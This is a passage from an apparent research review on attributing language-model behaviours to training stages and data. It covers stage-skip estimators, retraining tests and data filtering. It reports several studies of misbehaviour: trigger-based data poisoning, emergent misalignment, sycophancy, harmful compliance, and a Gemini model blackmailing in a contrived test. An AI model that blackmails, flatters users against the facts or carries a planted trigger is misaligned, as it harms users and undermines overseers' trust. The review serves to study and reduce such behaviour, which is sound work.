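These are exact differences between a run that took the step and one that skipped it. The next task is to carry them forward to the end of training. Two runs with slightly different parameters also have slightly different gradients, and the curvature H converts one difference into the other. At each later step, the differences become

u_new = (H + λI)d + μu

d_new = d − ηu_new.

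Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0 with no velocity, and its loss is ½(θ − 1)². With η = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and no weight decay, the first update moves θ to 0.1 and the velocity to −1. A second run skips this update, so it is still at 0 with no velocity. After one more step in each run, the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.18, because the velocity from the first update is still moving the first run forward. Without momentum, the gap would have shrunk to 0.09.

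Once d has reached the end of training, its dot product with the gradient of f at θ_K estimates the effect of that one update on behavior. Since d doesn't depend on f, the developer can calculate d once and reuse it for any test that has a gradient. The estimated effect of a stage is the sum of the estimated effects of its updates.

### The error bound

The curvature of the original run describes the counterfactual run well only while the two stay close together. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated effect is at most

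½ C D² exp[2ηΛ(K − t₁)].

D is the total size of the changes the stage's updates make to the parameters and velocity. A stage with twice the D has up to four times the error. C depends mainly on how quickly the curvature changes as the parameters move. Λ measures how strongly a training step can amplify a small difference, and K − t₁ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training.

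The effects of early stages are the hardest to estimate because more training steps follow them. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before the end. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

Experiments that disturb a model during training support the general pattern. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changes as small as 0.01% of a network's weights in the first few steps lead to a very different final network, while the same changes matter much less once 0.5% of training has passed. But sensitivity doesn't always keep declining after that. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to a 77-million-parameter language model at different points in a 5,000-step run. After 1,000 further steps,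 a change at step 2,000 had altered the model's top prediction for about 27% of tokens, compared with at most 1.5% for a change at step 4,000. With two other random seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The average loss barely moved in all these cases, so a stage's effect on individual answers may be much harder to estimate than its effect on an average score.

### Comparison with retraining

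Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator by skipping stages and repeating the rest of the training, first on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In one test they trained a small network on 100 images with all the 4s removed, then inserted a single 4 at step 30. The estimated effect of this step was highest for recognizing the same 4 and other 4s, slightly negative for a 9, which looks similar, and near zero for a 2. In other tests they mislabeled five batches, or trained in three stages with images upright, rotated by 45 degrees and rotated by 90 degrees. The average correlation between estimated and actual effects across test images was 0.946, compared with 0.942 for an adapted version of Data Value Embedding.

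The other tests used three stages with different data:

- **CelebA:** an image classifier learned to recognize blond hair from photographs of celebrities.
- **CivilComments:** a Gemma-3 language model learned to classify comments as toxic or not. The three stages used comments that mentioned Christians, Black people and men.
- **Chest X-rays:** a classifier learned to detect enlarged hearts, first from US images, then Spanish and then Vietnamese ones.

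The table gives the correlations with retraining, with those for Data Value Embedding in parentheses.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 (0.44) | 0.70 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.42) |
| CivilComments | 0.86 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.85) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.74 (0.70) |

Zhang and colleagues' estimator is better in eight of the nine cases. Later stages have higher correlations on CelebA, as the bound suggests, but the last stage has the lowest correlation on X-rays. The third column matters less than it seems to, because skipping the last stage leaves the checkpoint saved after stage 2, which a developer can test directly instead of estimating.

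The retraining runs also differ slightly from the definition. They reset the velocity and restart the learning-rate schedule at the start of each stage, as developers often do, whereas the estimator carries the velocity difference into the next stage. This probably matters only for the first few steps of that stage.

### Skipping the stages that scored highest

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to look for the source of a spurious correlation. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with gender, so a model meant to recognize hair color may partly learn to recognize women. They divided an ordinary training run into ten consecutive stages and scored each one for its effect on the log-probability of the correct gender label. They then retrained without the highest- or lowest-scoring stages. Skipping the top two lowered the log-probability by 0.113, which multiplies the probability by 0.89.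 Skipping the bottom one raised the log-probability by 0.086.

The same test on CivilComments, where toxicity is correlated with mentions of a religious identity, gave eight stages positive scores and two stages negative scores. Skipping the three highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and skipping the two with negative scores strengthened it.

The increases are more convincing than the decreases. Eight of the ten stages contributed to the association, so skipping any three would probably have weakened it, if only because the model trained for less time. A control run that skipped three random stages would show how much the ranking adds. A developer would also want to know whether the model still recognized hair color and toxicity as well as before.

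The method works less well when the cause doesn't coincide with a stage. Zhang and colleagues added poisoned images to the training data of an image classifier, so that it would give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appeared. When the poisoned images filled a few batches, the scores clearly identified those batches. When every batch contained some, the scores no longer separated clean from poisoned training. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring individual examples in that case.

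### Why a high correlation can hide the wrong size

Correlation doesn't change if every estimate is 35 times too small. Koh and colleagues found that their influence estimates ranked groups of examples well but were usually too small. They also constructed cases in which even the correlation does not hold.

The design of the stage estimator makes such errors likely. Suppose that training has three stages, each of which moves a different parameter from 0 toward 1 by gradient descent on the loss ½(θ − 1)². The step size is 0.1, there is no momentum or weight decay, and the behavior measure is the sum of the three parameters. The stages don't interact at all, yet the estimates are badly wrong:

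| Updates in the stage | Actual effect of skipping it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.328 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.029 |

Skipping just one of the 50 updates would barely change the result, because the other 49 would bring the parameter almost as close to 1. Adding up these 50 tiny effects therefore underestimates the effect of skipping all the updates, so the longest stage gets the smallest score even though it has the largest actual effect. Adding leave-one-out effects for redundant examples causes the same error.

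The error bound doesn't rule this out, because its proof analyzes a different calculation from the estimator Zhang and colleagues define. Their estimator carries each update through the rest of its own stage and then through the later stages. The calculation in the proof adds up the stage's updates as they occurred, without shrinking them, and carries the total forward only through the later stages. In the example, the curvature is constant and the behavior measure is linear, so C is zero and the bound implies an exact estimate. The proof's calculation does give the correct values, which are 0.410, 0.878 and 0.995.

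The version in the proof seems the better choice for a whole stage. It also needs less information about the stage, only the parameters and velocity before and after it, although it still requires the curvature of every later step. In practice, the difference between the versions matters more the closer a stage comes to its own optimum. It should be small for brief stages with a low learning rate, which may be one reason the published correlations are high.

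Those correlations also compare test items within one stage. They show whether the method can identify which images or comments a stage affected most, but assigning accountability requires comparing stages. A better check would compare each stage's average estimated effect with its average actual effect, and report the slope as well as the correlation.

More exact derivatives would not solve this problem. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates exactly how the final model responds to a small change in the weight of each training example, by working backward through the whole run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that this takes about as much compute as training and predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. The prediction is still a sum of small individual effects, so for the stage with 50 updates it would also be 0.029. *MathaMAGICal*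 (2026) reports that the method's accuracy depends on the training recipe, that one of the quantities it tracks grows too large for the computer to represent over a full run, and that its ranking of blocks of training data may not hold for another random seed.

### Skip effects don't divide the total

Even perfect estimates would be leave-one-out effects, which need not add up to the total change. The experiment by Lu and colleagues illustrates how large the gap could be, although they replaced a block of pretraining text rather than skipping it. On unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, the same DPO training lowered the refusal rate by 51.9 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 35.7 points in the copy trained on safety text.

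Suppose that the two copies refused equally often before DPO, as they roughly did across benchmarks. Using safety text instead of web text raises refusal after DPO by 16.2 points, and DPO lowers refusal in the safety copy by 35.7 points. These effects add up to −19.5 points, but the change from the web copy before DPO to the safety copy after it is −35.7. The benefit of the safety text appears only during DPO, so DPO's −35.7 already includes it, and adding the 16.2 points counts it twice.

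### When the model writes its own training data

The estimator assumes that later stages would have used the same batches if an earlier stage had been skipped. That is reasonable for SFT on a fixed dataset and for DPO on fixed pairs of responses. But in RL, the model learns from answers it generates, so skipping SFT would change the RL data as well as the starting parameters.

Suppose SFT teaches a model to refuse, and a later RL stage penalizes harmful answers. The recorded RL run contains almost no harmful answers, and so almost no penalties. Without SFT, the model would have given many harmful answers, and RL would have trained it to stop. Replaying the recorded batches leaves out this correction, so the estimator would exaggerate how much the final model's safety depends on SFT. The same problem arises when the SFT model writes the preference pairs, or when developers filter RL prompts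 by what the current model can solve.

Attribution within RL has its own problems. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer a nonsense word with a particular code by giving extra reward to some early responses containing it. Gradient-based methods found the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the code, did about as well. The model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers receive the same reward. The extra reward made the answers' rewards differ, so the methods were mostly detecting which steps had trained the model at all. The strength of the behavior also varied by seed, with the code appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses across three runs with otherwise identical settings.

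### How far the method is from a full pipeline

No published test covers a language model that went through pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL. Zhang and colleagues' language experiments are on comment classification. Their largest timing test used a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but they trained only 788,000 parameters added to it. The full calculation scales with the square of the number of parameters, so they treat each layer separately and ignore how a change in one layer affects the others. They describe use on large models as an open question.

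Their formula also doesn't fit AdamW, because skipping an update changes how AdamW rescales later ones. Deng and colleagues' AdamW version scores individual examples rather than whole stages. They can also predict the size of the error from the original run alone. In small image classifiers, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. A similar prediction for stage scores could help a developer decide which stages to retrain.

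*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, includes Deng and colleagues' method, but the developer has to record the optimizer's internal state during training. Outside evaluators who have only the released checkpoints can't reconstruct that state. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) works from checkpoints, but it measures how far each example moves the model toward its final parameters. That measurement reveals little about refusal or sycophancy, and it doesn't show what would have happened without a stage.

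For a pipeline with few stages, retraining may even be faster than estimation. In the largest Pythia test, ordinary training took 979 seconds, recording the run added 70 seconds, and calculating the scores took another 1,497, so the estimates took 1.6 times as long as training. If that run had three equally long stages, finding the effect of the third would require no training, finding the effect of the second would require repeating the third, and finding the effect of the first would require repeating the second and third. This adds up to one full run and gives measured effects instead of estimates. With ten equal stages, retraining would take 4.5 full runs, and the estimator would be faster. For a developer who wants to know what DPO did before a short RL stage, repeating the RL stage without DPO is therefore the better choice. The estimator is better suited to finding suspicious periods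 within a long run.

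## Does the behavior go away when the blamed data are removed?

In 2026, several research groups removed the training data they blamed for a behavior and retrained the model. In the most successful case, most of the behavior disappeared. In other cases, removing the blamed data reduced the behavior little more than removing the same amount of data at random.

### Harmful compliance in Olmo 2

The successful case is Olmo 2 7B, from the generation before Olmo 3. The model refused harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it still refused them in their plain form but often complied if the request included an instruction about format. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the DPO model refused every time, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

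Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces this change to particular preference pairs. The researchers, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, collected 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with only because of the format instruction. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and averaged its internal activity over each response. For each request, they subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's average to get a vector that points from refusing toward complying. The probe, v, is the average of these 150 vectors.

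Each preference pair gets a vector d in the same way, from the activity on the accepted response minus the activity on the rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity

v · d / (|v| |d|),

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method needs no gradients, and scoring the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one GPU, a tenth of the time the gradient-based alternative needed. To check that v was connected to the behavior, the researchers added it to the SFT model's internal activity. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only if they included a format instruction.

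In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the accepted and rejected responses | 78% |
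| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

The researchers measured the reductions on 120 requests from real conversations, separate from the 150 they had used to build the probe. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by an LLM judge or by the gradient-based method was less effective than using the probe, but both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

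Only the first figure shows what happens without the blamed pairs. Swapping the responses also trains the model to refuse in those cases, so the 78% includes the effect of 30,000 new safety examples. The third change probably removed far more data than the first, which removed 8% of the pairs. The responses came from 20 models, and if all 20 contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one of any given four. Different ranking methods also selected different sets of four models, so the 84% is weak evidence against any particular model.

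The lowest-scoring pairs trained the opposite behavior, since their accepted response to a similar request was a refusal. A ranking of this dataset could therefore support either explanation, which was Sun and colleagues' objection to such rankings. Retraining partly answers that objection by showing that the 30,000 pairs contributed to the behavior, but it also shows that over a third of the behavior didn't depend on them.

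### Filtering Olmo 3's SFT data

Rosser and Lee tried to remove a wider range of behaviors and mostly failed. They used a cheaper version of Olmo 3's SFT stage, starting from the midtrained 7B model and training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviors that became more common during this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
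- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behavior, they ranked the training examples with an LLM judge, a probe, a comparison of internal activity similar to Goodfire's, and EK-FAC. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

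Filtering clearly reduced only one behavior, refusal. For the others, removing the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model had barely learned to act as an assistant in that training run, and it scored like the midtrained model on the other behaviors too.

Removing 10% of the data left the model just as likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, which is especially surprising because fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The judge may have missed some of these examples, because its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for general patterns such as deference and hedging. But the other methods didn't have those instructions. In a separate experiment that needed no ranking, Rosser and Lee deleted every marker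 for bold text from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

Rosser and Lee also trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone. Six of the seven behaviors still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. The seventh, refusal, did not increase. When they added the examples that had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. For refusal, removing the examples and adding them both point to the same data, which is stronger evidence than either test alone.

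### Were the attribution methods broken?

To find out whether their methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee applied them to a mixture in which they knew the cause of the behavior. It contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the bad advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow flawed data also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Each method removed 6,000 examples:

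| Method | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.0% |

Most of the methods worked well here, so broken tools can't be the whole explanation for the failures on Olmo's SFT data. But this task was much easier, because half of the examples were bad and all of the bad ones were of the same kind. The table also shows that retraining is necessary, because counting the bad examples removed is not enough to judge a method. EK-FAC removed more of them than the comparison of internal activity did, but it reduced misalignment much less.

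In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four data mixtures, each half benign and half harmful or incorrect. Ordinary influence functions can favor examples that merely share words with the response being studied. Concept Influence instead estimates how an example affects an internal direction linked to a trait, such as "evil". Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced that trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

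Kowal and colleagues also tried a simpler method that measures how strongly each example activates the direction, without computing gradients. It was about 20 times as fast and worked well when the bad data resembled the misbehavior. It sometimes failed completely when the bad data were incorrect solutions to math problems, which don't resemble the misbehavior even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

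### When either dataset is enough

Removing data can have little effect even if the attribution is correct. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers at these rates:

| Trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 5% |
| A only | 40% |
| B only | 40% |
| A and B | 42% |

Removing either A or B lowers the rate by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 37, because either dataset alone is enough to raise the rate by 35 points. A developer who tested only the single removals might wrongly conclude that neither dataset mattered much. The interaction is 42 − 40 − 40 + 5 = −33 points. The two safety datasets discussed earlier overlap in the same way, but here the datasets are harmful.

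A leave-one-out effect may therefore be small because the removed data have no influence on the behavior or because other data can take their place. Training on A alone or removing A and B together distinguishes these explanations.

Filtering is much harder when the redundancy extends over thousands of examples. Suppose that 10,000 examples encourage a behavior and any 500 of them are enough to produce it in full. A filter that finds 94% of them leaves 600, so the behavior is as strong as before after retraining, and the developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter found the wrong examples. Retraining weakens the behavior only if the filter misses fewer than 500.

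Emergent misalignment seems to work much like this. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways, with 12 training runs for each:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
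|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, but 1% was not enough. A developer could therefore remove 95% of the bad advice at random and see no improvement.

The influence scores were still informative. Models trained only on the most influential tenth of the data were misaligned about 20 points more often than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth were misaligned about 20 points less often. The examples differ a lot in strength, but almost any few hundred of them are enough to cause the problem. Paulo and colleagues note that their method can't detect interactions between examples, so it wouldn't reveal this redundancy without the retraining.

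The most influential examples also depend on the model. For career and educational advice, the correlation between two models' influence scores was sometimes negative, whereas two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering a model's training data by another model's scores was less effective than filtering by its own, so a list of the examples that made one model misaligned is an unreliable guide to cleaning the data for another.

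The number of bad examples needed to cause misalignment also depends on the rest of the training data. About 300 bad examples caused substantial misalignment when Paulo and colleagues trained on nothing else. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, 163 bad examples among nearly 6,000 benign ones caused none. The two studies used different advice, training and judges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the benign examples probably counteracted some of the bad advice.

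Desirable behaviors can also survive the removal of most of the training data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that looked safest gave the same score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Part of the safety benefit may come from training on less data, and both evil scores are low. But the result suggests that a developer can sometimes filter out most of a dataset without losing the abilities it was meant to teach.

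### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Data can also teach a model a behavior that none of the examples visibly contains. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answer was wrong. The model changed its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

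The DPO data offer no obvious explanation. Only 4% of the 260,000 preference pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. None of the 11 shows a model abandoning a correct answer. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false assumption, that response was accepted only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, training on these data should make a model disagree when the user is wrong.

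Blank and colleagues attribute the change to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the accepted response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. If model C wrote all the accepted responses and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

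where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. A model that learns this reward will favor whatever C is more likely to say than R. That can include giving in to the user, even if neither model does so anywhere in the dataset.

They tested this explanation by changing the models while keeping the prompts. Training only on the Qwen pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the accepted and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the 12% before DPO. They also trained models on responses from 15 different pairs of teacher models. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this ratio may partly reflect the teachers' difference in ability. Still, the swap leaves little doubt that the contrast between the two Qwen models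 caused the increase.

Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, twice as many as in the Olmo 2 study, but this had little effect on sycophancy. Filtering failed because the dataset was redundant. Random samples of about 75,000 Qwen pairs were enough to produce as much sycophancy as all of it, so more than 70% of the data was unnecessary for the behavior. Removing any 60,000 pairs still leaves at least 65,000 Qwen pairs, along with many other pairs that also increase sycophancy to some extent. The filter could have worked only if the signal had been concentrated in the pairs it removed.

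The 70% doesn't apply to every selection, however. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the other large part of the dataset, in which GPT-4.1 chose between responses from many models, they saw less than half of the increase. A developer who kept only those pairs would remove much of the sycophancy without having to identify any sycophantic examples. Here it is more useful to attribute the behavior to the source of the responses than to individual examples, and the same may be true for the four models in the Olmo 2 study.

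These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the model abandoned correct answers only 3.3 points more often after DPO. The difference remains when both results are expressed as odds, since the odds of giving in rose by a factor of about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' test and 1.15 in Yang and colleagues' test. But Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, including justifications and citations, while Blank and colleagues used short objections such as "Are you sure?" The model may have already learned to give in to strong objections before DPO, and DPO may mainly have made it give in to weak ones. If so, the stage blamed for the behavior depends on how forceful the test's objections are.

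Text with no apparent connection to a behavior can affect how far the behavior spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When they added the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems" to the training examples, it boxed 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. A judge looking for text that encourages boxing would have no reason to flag the added sentence.

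Filtering can be unreliable even when the researchers planted the behavior themselves. In an experiment in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, altering 5% of the SFT and DPO data gave a model traits such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence. The researchers then tried four ways to stop the model from learning each trait. Removing the tokens most associated with a trait was less reliable for broad traits than the other three methods, which kept the data and changed the prompt, the reward or the model's internal activity during training.

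### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee favor another explanation, in which the midtrained model could already act as an assistant with most of the seven traits and SFT mainly made it do so consistently. On this view, SFT elicits the traits, whereas redundancy usually means that many examples teach them. This is plausible because Olmo's midtraining data include instruction data from Tülu 3, some of which the developers reused for SFT.

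Filtering alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because elicitation can itself cause redundancy. If any assistant-like example elicits the trait, the examples are interchangeable, and removing some of them has little effect. But elicitation more easily explains why coding problems made a model lean liberal, since it's hard to see how they could have taught that.

Rosser and Lee also looked for the traits directly in the midtrained model. That model gave a usable answer to only 14.5% of the test questions, compared with 49% after their SFT, so a simple comparison can't separate differences in traits from differences in the ability to answer. They tried counting only usable answers and, separately, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," to encourage it to respond like an assistant. Both changes narrowed the gap, which disappeared for some traits but remained substantial for bold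 text, validating feelings and refusal, the traits that coding data had reproduced least well.

Another test cut off the SFT model's responses just before a trait appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model usually showed the trait too, except when the trait was refusal or validating feelings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the opening contains the SFT model's reasoning, which may already lead toward the trait.

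These tests suggest that SFT taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings, but filtering the data removed only the refusals. So knowing that a stage taught a behavior is not enough to predict whether removing data will undo it. Refusal may be easier to remove because few examples other than explicit refusals teach it. This explanation would also fit the Olmo 2 study, where the blamed pairs directly rewarded complying over refusing.

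Similar evidence suggests that misaligned personas exist before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that become more active when a model learns from misaligned data. Artificially activating single features made otherwise aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination. These results support the view that fine-tuning amplifies something the model already has, but showing that the stories created the features would require pretraining a model without those stories.

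### Replacing responses instead of removing them

A better test is to keep the prompts and change who writes the responses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already reported in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) that versions of Gemini trained only with pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on most safety tests. SFT data therefore seemed a natural place to remove unwanted traits, but filtering the data often failed to remove them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) investigates the reasons.

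The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with responses from different models. They examined three traits of the finished Gemini model: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, and doubting that the year is 2026. Negative emotion was weaker after training on Olmo's prompts than on Gemini's own, but it depended little on which model had written the responses. The other two traits appeared after training on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after training on the responses in Olmo's own data. These runs used the same pretrained model and prompts, so pretraining alone did not determine either trait.

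They then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts on which at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 prompts that led to role-play. The trait disappeared when the team used Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for all the others, but almost nothing changed when they removed the prompts instead.

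Which data mattered depended on whether the researchers removed the data or replaced them. Without the 734 prompts, the model seems to have inferred how to treat dates from the rest of Gemini's responses. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's gave the model direct examples of different behavior. Writing better responses to a few hundred prompts may therefore repair a model when deleting the prompts doesn't.

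For blackmail and doubts about the date, this experiment rules out the simplest version of elicitation, in which a trait appears whatever the SFT responses are like. But Gemini's responses could still have elicited the traits by leading the model to adopt a persona it knew from pretraining. To separate teaching from elicitation, one would also have to vary the earlier training. A developer could midtrain two copies of a model, one with data that show the trait and one with the same prompts answered by a model without it. Each copy would then go through SFT twice, with responses from a teacher that has the trait and from one that doesn't. Two of the four resulting models distinguish the explanations:

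| Midtraining responses | SFT responses | Prediction if SFT teaches the trait | Prediction if SFT elicits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | Without the trait | Absent | Present |
| Without the trait | With the trait | Present | Absent |

The teacher models should differ as little as possible apart from the trait. The developer should choose them by testing their behavior, because Blank and colleagues' results show that reading the responses may not reveal the trait. If the trait appeared only when both stages contained it, the cause would be an interaction between the stages, and neither "taught" nor "elicited" would describe it well.

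Rosser and Lee ran a rough version of part of this experiment by starting SFT from the model before midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on narrow data reproduced fewer of the traits. One would expect both results if midtraining had supplied some of the traits. But skipping midtraining also removed most of the model's training in acting as an assistant, and the model needed four times as much SFT to give coherent answers. Changing only the responses that show the trait would avoid that problem.

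## Can a change be traced to a reward or objective?

When Google DeepMind replaced the responses in Gemini's SFT data, the training objective stayed the same. Data and objective are harder to separate in RL because the model generates its own training data. The reward determines which responses become more likely, and the updated model then generates the next batch. A different reward at the first step therefore leads to different data at every later step.

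The effects can continue after RL ends, because developers often use one model's responses as SFT data for the next:

reward → updated model → new responses → finished model → SFT data for the next model

Suppose a company trained an old model with a reward that happened to favor a catchphrase. It then trains a new model by SFT on the old model's responses, followed by RL with the same reward. The table shows how often the new model would use the catchphrase in four versions of this history:

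| | New RL without the reward | New RL with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model trained without the reward** | 1% | 3% |
| **Old model trained with the reward** | 5% | 12% |

If the company removes the reward from the new RL stage but keeps the SFT data, the catchphrase rate falls from 12% to 5%, so the reward's effect is 7 points. If neither model had trained with the reward, the SFT data would have been different too and the rate would be 1%, so the effect is 11 points. Statisticians call the 7 points a direct effect and the 11 points a total effect. The company needs the direct effect to predict what happens if it only removes the reward now, whereas someone asking where the catchphrase came from needs the total effect. An analyst who holds the SFT data fixed would attribute the other 4 points to SFT.

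Training data alone can reproduce almost all of a reward's effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every response from RL runs of 1,000 steps. They trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the responses in their original order, without using rewards or separating right answers from wrong ones. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model scored 71.9 points below the finished RL model, while the imitator scored only 0.3 points below it. Another copy, trained repeatedly on just the last batch, came within 0.9 points.

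The reward had close to zero direct effect when the responses were held fixed, but it was still essential. The starting model wrote the first batch, and a model learns nothing on average by imitating its own responses. Later batches were better only because earlier rewards had improved the model that wrote them. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the oldest responses.

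These tests measured reasoning, but saved responses could carry a safety-relevant trait in the same way. In Google DeepMind's experiment, blackmail depended on which model had written the SFT responses. If that model acquired a trait through RL, SFT only passed it on. A stage-by-stage sum for the new model would still attribute the trait to SFT, because the reward was used to train the other model.

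### How much a reward can change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how a reward changes a behavior when training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model shows the behavior in a fraction p of its responses to a prompt. If the reward has only a weak influence on training, the rate changes by approximately

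βp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for responses with and without the behavior, and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward.

The same reward can therefore have different effects on different models. If β(r₁ − r₀) is 0.2, a model that shows the behavior half the time will show it about 5 percentage points more often, while a model that shows it 1% of the time will show it only about 0.2 points more often. A model that never shows it won't change, because there are no such responses to reward. Part of the reward's apparent effect depends on earlier training, which determined p.

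Average rewards can wrongly predict which behavior training will increase when optimization is strong. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. Every correction receives a reward of 1, while 90% of the agreeing responses receive 0 and the other 10% receive 5. Corrections therefore average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.5. Ideal training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β × reward), where a higher β means stronger optimization. With β at 0.1, agreement falls slightly, to 49%. With β at 1, it rises to 85%, because the agreeing responses with a reward of 5 become much more likely.

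The reward can also come from data. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between responses, and Shapira and colleagues show how a bias toward agreement in those choices can become a higher reward for agreement. In that case, both the reward and the preference data that produced it caused the sycophancy.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it was concentrated in Nerdy, a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

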